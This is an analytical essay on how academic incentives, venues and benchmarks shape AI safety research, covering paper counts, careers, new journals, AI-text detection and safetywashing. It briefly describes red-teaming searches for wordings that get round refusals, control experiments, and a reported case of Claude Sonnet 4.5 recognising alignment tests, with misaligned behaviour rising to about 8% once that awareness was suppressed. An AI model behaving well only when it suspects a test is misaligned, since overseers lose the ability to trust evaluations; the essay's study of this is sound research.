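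On this basis, the six universities produced 3,578 papers, of which 438 (about 12%) were on safety and reliability. The companies produced 1,527, of which 255 (about 17%) were on safety and reliability. The universities wrote 1.7 times as many of these papers as the companies, but they would have written about 160 more if they had devoted the same share of their output to the subject.

These percentages are not comparable with the 6–8% at the main conferences. The study's definition is wider and includes bias, privacy and the effects of products already in use. The study also covers only generative AI, where safety questions come up more often than in machine learning as a whole.

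The company figures are also biased, because the study includes research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not conference papers, but leaves out anything that appears only on Meta's website. The study covers only leading American universities, so the result may not hold for others. A less prominent department might do almost no safety research, or might find it an easier way to get noticed.

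The companies compare much better with the universities on citations than on number of papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. The data leave out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations and would widen the gap. Google DeepMind also published more papers on safety and reliability than any of the six universities.

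The study adds up five years of papers, so it cannot test the part of the 2023 forecast about universities growing faster than companies. Counts of published papers may also be a misleading measure of that growth. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the study suggests the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

The research that companies still publish may also differ from the rest of their work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* checked how well papers at five AI conferences described their code, data and experiments. Papers with company authors described them less well than university papers until 2017, but have done so better since 2018, around when company papers' share of the total began to fall. One possible explanation in the study is that the remaining company papers are essentially academic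 research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the safety work closest to the companies' products is the least likely to reach a conference.

### Counting people

The number of papers can grow without many people committing to the subject. In the best available count of authors, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers were all on the safety side of their safety–ethics divide. Only 1,233 of them had more than one such paper, and the other 87% had only one.

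That turnover is large, but several things exaggerate it. Many people published their first safety paper only recently and have had little time to write another, and the data do not include ICML or NeurIPS 2025. A further 2,328 people had several papers that mixed safety and ethics, and some of them may work mostly on safety. Some of the one-time authors will have been students who left research, or specialists who helped with a single experiment. On the ethics side, 86% of people had also appeared only once.

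The total is still an upper limit for alignment, since it includes people at companies and many who work on robustness in general. Adding the mixed authors to the repeat safety authors gives about 3,600 people who had published more than once. This is consistent with Christiano's estimate that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, because most of the 3,600 probably work on something broader.

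None of these sources gives the number of professors who have redirected their groups to alignment or of students writing alignment theses. A survey could help estimate these numbers by following everyone whose first safety paper appeared in 2024, when the numbers jumped, and recording where they work and whether they published another by 2028. If most did, the growth in papers would look more like the start of a lasting academic field than like many people briefly working on a fashionable subject.

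## Careers, peer review and places to publish

Roytburg and Miller found that 87% of the people they counted on the safety side of their divide had published only one safety paper. They are more likely to write another if the first one helps their careers. Universities reward researchers mainly for publishing, so a topic can spread because papers on it get published, even if nobody has decided that it matters. A topic that many professors think important can fail to spread because the work takes too long or no respected venue will publish it.

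### How rewards reach a topic

The cycle starts with papers at venues that other researchers recognise. A student with several such papers has a better chance of a postdoctoral post and then an assistant professorship. The new professor applies for grants on the same subject, since a proposal is more convincing from someone with results in the area. The grants pay for students, who begin with their adviser's code, data and unanswered questions, so their first papers are usually on the same topic. About five years later, some of them apply for academic jobs themselves.

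Committees rely on papers partly because few of their members can judge research in every specialism. Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman, who wrote that biologists had used the paper to assess, fund, hire and promote one another for a century. Where a paper appears also matters. In The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), a philosopher who doubts that journals are a good guide to quality still warns students that others will judge them by where they publish. The belief that prestigious journals publish better work partly makes itself true, because authors send them what they consider their best work and some of their reviewers apply higher standards. Machine learning has fewer prestigious venues than philosophy, so the effect may well be stronger there.

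Committees could read the papers instead, but Munger points out that reading does not count towards tenure either. Many academics have privately admitted to him that they barely read because they are busy writing.

This cycle doesn't work against alignment as such. The main conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year, and the people who write them will train students to write more. But students learn their adviser's way of working along with the subject, including how long a project normally takes.

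### A second-year student's choice

Suppose a second-year student wants to work on alignment and will apply for academic jobs in three years. The student could spend four months building a red-teaming benchmark, a standard set of attacks for measuring how easily models misbehave. Or the student could spend two years on a project that may fail, trying to prove that a weak overseer can catch a stronger model's mistakes under certain conditions and then testing the proof in experiments.

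Some simple assumptions make the options comparable. The student can submit to a main conference every four months and hears back four months later. Each submission of a benchmark has a 25% chance of acceptance, about the conferences' usual rate. The two-year study has a 40% chance of producing a result, and reviewers accept that result half the time. The student gives up on a paper after three rejections, and resubmitting takes no time.

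| Plan for the three years | Expected papers before the job market | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks, one after another | 4.2 | 0.2% |
| The study, then two benchmarks | 1.0 | 27% |
| Two benchmarks, then the study | 1.4 | 14% |

The student who writes only benchmarks ends up with about four times as many papers as the one who starts with the study. Most of the difference comes from how long the study takes. Even if the study were certain to produce a result, the student who starts with it could expect only 1.6 papers. Writing two benchmarks first is safer, but it leaves time to submit the study only once, which cuts its chance of being published before the job market from 35% to 20%.

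The first two plans are equally attractive only if a hiring committee values the study as much as about ten benchmarks. Some committees might, since a proof that changed how people thought about supervision would make a student famous, and a letter from a respected professor can explain why a failed attempt was impressive. But the student has to choose three years earlier, without knowing who will be on the committee.

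In practice, students work with others, so one attempting the two-year study can also be second author on a friend's benchmark. Few people could write eight benchmarks in a row, and reviewers would probably tire of them. These facts narrow the gap between the two choices but are unlikely to close it. The student's adviser may also need results to report to a funder long before the two years are over.

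### Conferences, workshops and established journals

The main conferences have tried to make room for riskier work. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to choose one of five types of contribution and gives reviewers guidance for each. The types are general papers, theoretical papers, applied papers, high-risk ideas with preliminary results, and negative results. The last two could suit the two-year study, but NeurIPS writes in its handbook for authors that the bar for each is "expected to be high". The main text also has to fit into nine pages, which is tight for a new argument and its proof.

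Position-paper tracks, such as those at ICML and NeurIPS, do not require experiments, so they suit researchers with a conceptual point about alignment. Students often first present alignment work at workshops. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue described below, complain that workshops filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and do not provide formal publications that help a career. Students can usually submit the same work to a main conference afterwards, so a workshop paper is useful mainly for feedback and meeting people.

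Among the smaller conferences, SaTML covers secure and trustworthy machine learning and suits work on attacks, defences and privacy. FAccT covers fairness, accountability and transparency, and takes papers from law and social science as well as computing. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in 2025 and tries to bring the safety and ethics communities together. Their reviewers are more likely to know the relevant literature, but a general machine-learning committee will probably give these conferences less weight than NeurIPS.

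A special track at a large conference can offer both reviewers who know the subject and a well-known venue. AAAI ran an AI alignment track for its 2026 meeting, with its own timetable. Authors submitted full papers by 1 August 2025 and received final decisions on 8 November.

Established journals have no annual deadline. Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) mainly judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a careful paper with a modest result has a better chance there. Journal papers can now be presented at conferences too. NeurIPS (2026) is presenting 88 this December: 64 from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. Judging by the titles, only a handful concern safety, including one on detecting malicious prompts and one on an index of how transparent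 AI developers are about their models.

Some specialists are moving away from conference reviewing. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of an annual conference, began accepting submissions all year. Its editors explained that a conference that assigns all its reviewers at once chooses them for their availability and not necessarily for their expertise. All decisions also have to go out on the same day, even if a reviewer has not reported. These problems are worse for subjects with few experts, such as alignment theory.

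### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is the only journal devoted to alignment that opened in this period. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit. Its senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford, University College London and the University of Toronto, and its advisers include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Philanthropic funds are paying for the first year.

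The Alignment Journal's editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They will reject most benchmark papers without review, along with tests of what models can do, attacks and defences that do not engage with theory, and interpretability results that make no formal claim. They would therefore reject the student's benchmark and consider the two-year study. They also want negative results, including attempts at a formal theory that failed for a reason the researcher can explain.

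If the journal published half of the failed studies, the student's chance of getting a paper out of the study would rise from 35% to 65%, and a committee would need to value the paper as much as about five benchmarks instead of ten. Half is a generous guess, since many failed projects produce nothing worth learning.

The Alignment Journal's founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Their example schedule starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review and adds a bonus for each week saved. One reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper's content, strengths and weaknesses. Authors do not have to endorse the summary, and can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept it. The founders tried such summaries at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and found very little conflict over them. They expect reviewing to cost about $3,000 per paper, which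 they compare with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

Paying reviewers may not solve the shortage, because some government employees and foreign students on education visas cannot accept payment. The Alignment Journal has not published any papers yet. Its website lists four under review, which together need nine reviewers and so far have three. One of the four is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely oversee an agent even though some of the reviewers are misaligned.

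The Alignment Journal has no standing with hiring committees so far. Its founders have arranged for the identifiers that libraries and databases use, and *An alignment journal coming soon* says they want writing and reviewing for it to be "credibly status-accruing". But The Sooty Empiric's point about prestige suggests that a new journal will find it hard to start, because authors who need a well-known name will send their best work elsewhere. Tenured professors and researchers at institutes can submit first at less risk. Students could reduce their risk by sending a short paper to NeurIPS and the full theory to the journal, which will not publish work that has appeared in another journal or conference but will consider a substantially extended version.

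Philosophers will also have a new venue, Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing, which will hold its first conference in Washington in June 2027 and publish an annual volume with Oxford University Press. It may have an easier start because philosophers already respect the publisher, but its subject is much wider than alignment.

### Preprints, forum posts and overloaded reviewers

Much safety research still appears first as a preprint, a company report or a forum post. The Alignment Journal's founders value the speed of this system, but say that while a few papers receive deep scrutiny, most get little expert attention. Universities treat forum comments as informal, so experts get no credit for writing them. A widely read forum post may help a student impress a safety nonprofit, but most hiring committees would not count it as a publication.

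On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server that hosts most machine-learning preprints, limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152.

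The cap probably affects few people. Even a student who writes eight benchmarks in three years would not reach it, and members of a large group can each submit their own papers. A prolific researcher who works alone, as many in alignment do, has more reason to worry.

Conference reviewers face the same flood of submissions. NeurIPS required authors in its 2026 position-paper track to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The track's chairs checked the submissions with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and described the process in a post for NeurIPS (2026). Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flags those it estimates are more than 75% likely to contain AI-written text. It flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%).

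A long passage can trigger the detector even if AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They then rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. Of these, 77 scored at least 90% on the stricter test, and the other 101 had lower scores but other evidence against them, such as an author who had submitted several suspect papers alone or had not declared any use of AI. For another 123 papers, the chairs asked for proof, such as earlier drafts, that the use of AI complied with the rules.

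The chairs' checks suggest that the stricter test is more likely to miss AI writing than to wrongly flag human writing. The chairs tested only ten passages in which AI had just corrected or lightly edited human writing, and the detector flagged none of them. Of ten papers written by ChatGPT, three scored below 90% on the stricter test. The rise in scores from earlier years is clearer. With the standard settings, the share of position papers scoring at least 50% rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. In the track for datasets and evaluations, the share scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% to 9.3%.

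Position papers attract more AI writing than papers that need an experiment, and conceptual work on alignment is often written as position papers. Someone with an original argument now competes for reviewers' attention with many people who submit arguments generated by a chatbot. Conferences and journals disagree about how much AI use to allow. The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, and may give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service that costs $30 to $50 a paper. Seth Lazar, one of the chairs who enforced the NeurIPS rule, is a senior editor of that journal and also an editor of the Oxford volume, which bans papers written by AI.

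Papers that take little effort to produce also weaken the reward cycle. Blekhman complains in Turner's essay that people can now produce a plausible paper without doing any research, so a paper no longer shows that its author can do science. If AI agents cut the time for a benchmark from four months to a few weeks, a committee will learn very little from a long list of benchmarks. Committees might then pay more attention to difficult work, which would help the student with the two-year study. They might also rely more on famous venues and advisers, which would help students who already have both.

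### The move to companies

Some young AI researchers are 100 times more likely than others to move to industry in the following year, according to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data from nearly seven million academic papers in OpenAlex, a public database. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite the finding in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay they wrote for *Nature* that was reprinted on Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security.

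The 100-fold figure compares researchers about five years into their careers whose work is among the most cited with researchers who have ten years' experience and average citations. It therefore combines the effects of youth and high citations, and does not mean that young researchers in general are 100 times more likely to leave. It is also a ratio, so it does not show how many leave. If the average researcher with ten years' experience had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving in a given year, a highly cited young researcher would have a one-in-ten chance.

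The data may also miss researchers who join a company and stop publishing, because a publication database records a change of employer only when someone publishes from the new address. Jurowetzki and colleagues also find that people's research tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to a company. That could reflect what companies ask for, and perhaps also what they allow their staff to publish.

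Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) also find that movers publish less. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, they estimate that moves to top firms reduce public output by about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. The 1,000 AI papers are few compared with the 44,832 AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal counted for 2025, but they would have come from the people companies most wanted to hire.

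The timing of the departures matters more for alignment than the number of papers, because a researcher would begin to recruit students about five years into a career. Established professors who leave can take their students with them. Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and money is all you need* traces the wider movement to a professor who sold his laboratory's startup to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students.

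Universities cannot match industry pay, but they can offer more freedom to publish. An essay on Schneier on Security reports that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20% less than companies that forbid it. The essay also recommends that tenure committees reward public goods such as open-source software and advice to governments. That would help alignment researchers in particular, because a professor who spends six months building a shared testing tool or advising a safety institute may have no paper to show for it.

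### Fellowships, joint posts and doctoral programmes

Fellowships give students a way into alignment when nobody in their department works on it. MATS ran a ten-week programme on alignment, security and governance from 28 September to 5 December 2026, according to PulseAugur's *AI alignment*. Those dates fall between the usual deadlines for ICLR and ICML, so a PhD student could submit one paper, spend the autumn at MATS and return having started another. A mentor there can also write a letter of recommendation that the student's own adviser could not.

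The same programme introduces students to companies and nonprofits that want to hire them. Students who accept an offer before finishing the PhD may do more alignment research and start sooner, but they will not supervise students at a university. A fellowship held during the PhD, like the one Mace AI pays for at Virginia, is more likely to keep a student in academia.

Some professors have built careers around alignment research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT, leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group there. Others divide their time between a university and a company. The Alignment Journal's announcement of its editors lists Benjamin Van Roy as a professor at Stanford and a team leader at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser to the journal who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a mathematics professor at Toronto and works on safety at OpenAI. Joint posts like these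 let professors work with both students and the newest models, although the company may still restrict what they can publish.

Doctoral programmes can recruit groups of students to the subject without waiting for individual professors to change direction. Britain's public research funder has supported a training centre in safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College, and a later one at the University of York on the safety of autonomous systems. Much of the centres' work concerns reliability and verification, so only some students will do alignment research in the strict sense. York's first students started in 2024, and most should reach the job market around 2028.

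## Which alignment problems academic norms favour and neglect

If students and professors mostly choose work that produces papers quickly, conference papers should be concentrated on problems that allow this. Silva and Oduro's counts and the public tracker's both divide safety papers by strand, so they can test this prediction.

### What the conferences publish

Each paper appears in the table once, under its main strand. The table leaves out papers on policy and strategy, and two classes that only Silva and Oduro used.

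| Strand | Tracker, 2019–2026 (2,328 papers) | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
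| Monitoring of running models | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Welfare of AI systems themselves | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

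Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's papers and 60% of the tracker's. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for only 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's papers (28 papers) and 4.3% of the tracker's. These four topics deal most directly with the catastrophes that safety organisations warn about, so on either count there is a large gap between the field's public case and what its conference papers study.

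The surveys disagree about individual strands mostly because they draw the boundaries between them differently. For example, the tracker has far more papers on adversarial robustness and far fewer on red-teaming, but the two strands together make up 25% of the papers in each survey. Silva and Oduro had their second model sort a sample of papers into seven broad groups of strands. It agreed with the first model on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.83, so these labels are much more reliable than the judgement about whether a borderline paper concerns safety at all.

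Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, though its output barely changed, from about six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025. Its share fell because the field as a whole, which produced only 34 safety papers in 2020, grew much faster.

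The kinds of evidence in safety papers are as concentrated as the topics. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers use automated metrics, which are scores computed by a program, and 37.6% analyse model internals. Only 1.1% include a study of people, and 0.4%, or about nine papers, audit a system. Ethics papers at the same conferences use automated metrics less often (68.5%) and study people about ten times as often. These figures come from abstracts, which may omit small user studies in both fields.

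### What makes a problem easy to publish

A reviewer has perhaps a few hours for each paper and usually cannot repeat its experiments. A student has a few months before the next deadline and the computers that the group owns. These constraints favour problems with five features:

- There is a score, so a reviewer can see whether the new method did better without having to decide what "better" means.
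- There is a baseline, an earlier method to beat.
- A small model is enough, so the student can run the experiment many times.
- A result is likely within months.
- Nothing has to stay secret, so the paper can describe the whole experiment and others can build on it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* how a new method in mainstream machine learning has to beat a baseline's score on an established benchmark, and how researchers replace easy benchmarks with realistic ones over time. Image recognition, for example, moved from handwritten digits to photographs of everyday objects.

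The next table applies the five features to typical projects in eight areas. The first four areas are common at conferences and the last four are rare. The entries are rough judgements.

| Problem | Score | Baseline | Small model enough | Result in months | No secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Adversarial robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
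| Alignment training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretability | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Control | yes | few | rarely | yes | mostly |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
| Agent foundations | no | no | no model needed | rarely | yes |
| Replications and negative results | yes | yes | often | yes | yes |

Red-teaming fits academic norms almost perfectly. A student can download a model that refuses harmful requests, write a program that searches for wordings that get round the refusals, and report the share of requests that succeed, with earlier attacks as the baseline. Adversarial robustness and alignment training also fit. In the first, the student develops defences against such attacks. In the second, the student compares a new training method with an old one on a standard test of how much people like the answers.

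A control experiment might test whether a weaker, trusted model can catch a stronger one trying to plant a flaw in a program. It is easy to score by how much harm gets through for a given loss of useful work, but the result means little unless the stronger model is good enough at hiding flaws to be worth guarding against. Dangerous-capability evaluations also need strong models, as well as experts to write the questions and provide a human baseline. Publishing the questions could help a criminal, and future models might learn the answers in training. In agent foundations, a theorist may spend years on a definition, and the reviewer then has to judge whether it is the right one.

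Replications and negative results have nearly all five features, because the original paper supplies the score, the baseline and often the code, but they lack novelty. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers can accept an interpretability paper purely because its method is new, and may dismiss a practical application as mere engineering. Similarly, an OpenAI researcher writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) that tests of whether researchers have understood part of a model are becoming stricter, but nobody wants to write a paper whose result looks no more impressive than an older one. Neither survey counted replications, so nobody knows exactly how rare they are.

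The academic preference for novelty also helps explain why interpretability is so popular. Orgad and colleagues say that it has no clear signals of success comparable to mainstream benchmarks, yet it is the largest research area in both surveys. A new way of looking inside a small model seems to be enough for a paper.

Without replication, a field can accept findings that are not real. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) re-ran four benchmarks for AI agents with the original code. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent will complete. In a sample of seven models, those that carried out less of the harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless records (a rank correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the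 researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A study that stopped at seven models could therefore have reported a trade-off that was not there. All five researchers list themselves as independent, so this check did not come from a university group.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Lack of access to strong models could also explain part of the pattern, because it probably holds back control research, dangerous-capability evaluations and some work on scheming. But it cannot explain the shortage of agent foundations research, which needs no model, or of work on model organisms, which a group can make from a small open-weight model.

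Access to data also affects which problems academics study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* includes a keyword search for papers on high-risk uses and effects of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up 6% of the generative AI papers from six leading universities and 4% of those from five companies. Such studies are difficult for university researchers because they cannot see the logs of how people use commercial products. The companies have the logs, yet a smaller share of their papers covered these topics. They may study the harms privately, since published findings could help people who sue them, so the comparison does not show how much academics would do with the same data.

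Companies' published safety work is also narrow, concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release. Nearly all the research on ethics and bias comes from universities. Alignment training is therefore popular for reasons beyond academic norms, including its obvious commercial use.

Some topics are new. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by the company's interpretability team, lists behaviours that earlier models did not show, including hints of scheming and awareness of being tested. A student could hardly have studied these in 2021. Such topics seem to be growing. The tracker found 151 papers on dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming and control, against Silva and Oduro's 45, even though it covers seven fewer conferences. Its 2026 papers probably explain part of the difference, although its model may also have assigned papers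 to these topics more generously. Newness does not explain the neglect of agent foundations, since foundational questions dominated the field before 2014.

The missing work may also be appearing elsewhere. Company reports on new models contain many dangerous-capability evaluations, and much research on scheming and control appears in preprints and forum posts. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where an academic evaluation would often go. The tracker's totals for 2023 match theirs exactly, so it probably left out the NeurIPS benchmark track as well. The counts therefore understate how much work researchers do on these problems. This undercount does not weaken the argument about academic norms, because researchers whose problems fit conferences badly would publish elsewhere.

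Filing each paper under one main strand also hides some work, so the number of papers with model organisms is probably well above five. The small number of control papers is harder to explain by undercounting. Even if the tracker had missed four out of every five, the corrected total would be 45, still under 2% of safety papers.

Lack of access and the novelty of the subject together explain much of the shortage of research on evaluations and model organisms, and some of the shortage of research on control and scheming. Academic norms seem to matter most in agent foundations, where neither of these explains the shortage.

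### Scores that track general capability

The prediction that universities will do the publishable parts of alignment research matters less if those parts are useful. But a field organised around scores may improve the scores without improving safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on the models of the time in *Safetywashing*, which NeurIPS published. Most of the team worked at universities or at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that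 the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

About half the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, had correlations with capability of 79% and 62%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had 81%. GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets used in scalable oversight experiments, had 78% and 89%. The ordinary capability tests averaged 68%. A company could therefore raise many of its safety scores by training a larger model and then describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

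Other benchmarks had low or negative correlations with capability. Those for three kinds of jailbreak, inputs that trick a model into answering harmful requests, ran from −28% to −43%. More capable models were also more sycophantic, repeating the user's preferred answer more often (−67%), and knew more that could help with weapons. Correlations for tests of bias were low, whether positive or negative. So of the strands that conferences favour, alignment training and scalable oversight were the most exposed to the problem, and red-teaming was among the least.

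The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of topic. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers given with confidence c that are right a fraction p of the time, the average score is (p − c)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a metric that uses only the first term.

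A benchmark whose scores correlate with general ability across different models may still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model, since the model's general ability then stays roughly fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this, but answer that researchers tend to stop controlling for general ability once a benchmark becomes popular. Later papers on images degraded by noise or blur, for example, stopped using metrics that had corrected for general accuracy. GPQA is also used in oversight experiments, which measure how much a weak judge improves with help, not the model's own score. Ren and colleagues also conclude that theoretical arguments about alignment are a counterproductive guide to research, but their data show only that such arguments predict benchmark correlations badly.

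### What followed

The models in the 2024 study are now far out of date, but later work found similar faults in newer benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. Two metrics from the same benchmark could support opposite conclusions about whether it measures capability.

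R-Judge's headline metric, F1, had a worse problem. It scored a program that always answers "unsafe" above five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so the program catches them all and about 53% of its warnings are correct, for an F1 of 0.69.

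AgentHarm rated the small Llama-3.1-8B the safest of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. It may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish harmful tasks. A company cannot determine which model is safe from a single score, although each score may be a fair measure of one behaviour.

The lack of variety among safety benchmarks may be a bigger fault than the choice of metric. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. It found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that researchers already understand, usually with a fixed list of prompts, and only two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 166 (79%), the main result is a simple pass or failure rate, so a rude answer and instructions for a weapon count as equal failures if both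 are on the list. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm. The five features favour a fixed list with a pass rate because anyone can run it in an afternoon and compare the result with last year's.

Pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. In Yu and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Haiku refused about 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common as requests about self-harm. Multiplying the frequency of each kind of request by the share the model didn't refuse gives roughly 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 9,000 per million for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, but their formula gives 9,000.) The benchmark scores differ modestly, while the rates of unrefused requests differ about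 800-fold. Neither comparison accounts for how serious the harm is.

The favoured strands still have value. Jailbreak research produced measures that do not improve automatically as models get larger, which is what Ren and colleagues asked for. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training specifically for safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would have. Alignment training can therefore make improvements that scaling does not, at least for kinds of failure that people already know how to test.

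### The argument over interpretability

Interpretability is the most important case because it is the largest strand and its practitioners have argued openly about whether it works. The argument became prominent when Google DeepMind's team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and helped found the field, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

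Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. These programs rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original activations with a given number of features. Several designs improved this score, but nobody knew what a better score implied. The team learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. It had expected simple detectors that used the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment.

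The reconstruction score shows how a metric can mislead a field. It had a baseline, worked on small models and improved within months, so it was well suited to publication. It also misled the team, who worked at a company, which suggests that academic careers are not the only cause.

The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are practical tests on present models that stand in for problems with future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in those tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had learned to recognise them. When researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to suspecting a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations on one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate method, did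 no better. The example is good evidence that working with internals is useful, since behavioural tests alone had given the wrong result. It is weaker evidence that the years spent trying to understand models in full were worthwhile.

Gao defends those attempts, arguing that future systems will differ from present ones and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Gao compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. Researchers have also made measurable progress. In 2022, they needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, components that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But those models were trained from scratch to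 be easy to understand, and a commenter doubted that a person could ever hold enough detail in mind to understand a large ordinary model in full.

Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing projects by their expected practical effect, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Someone else replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third commenter had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems and thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. They disagree about how science advances, and results on current models are unlikely to settle that.

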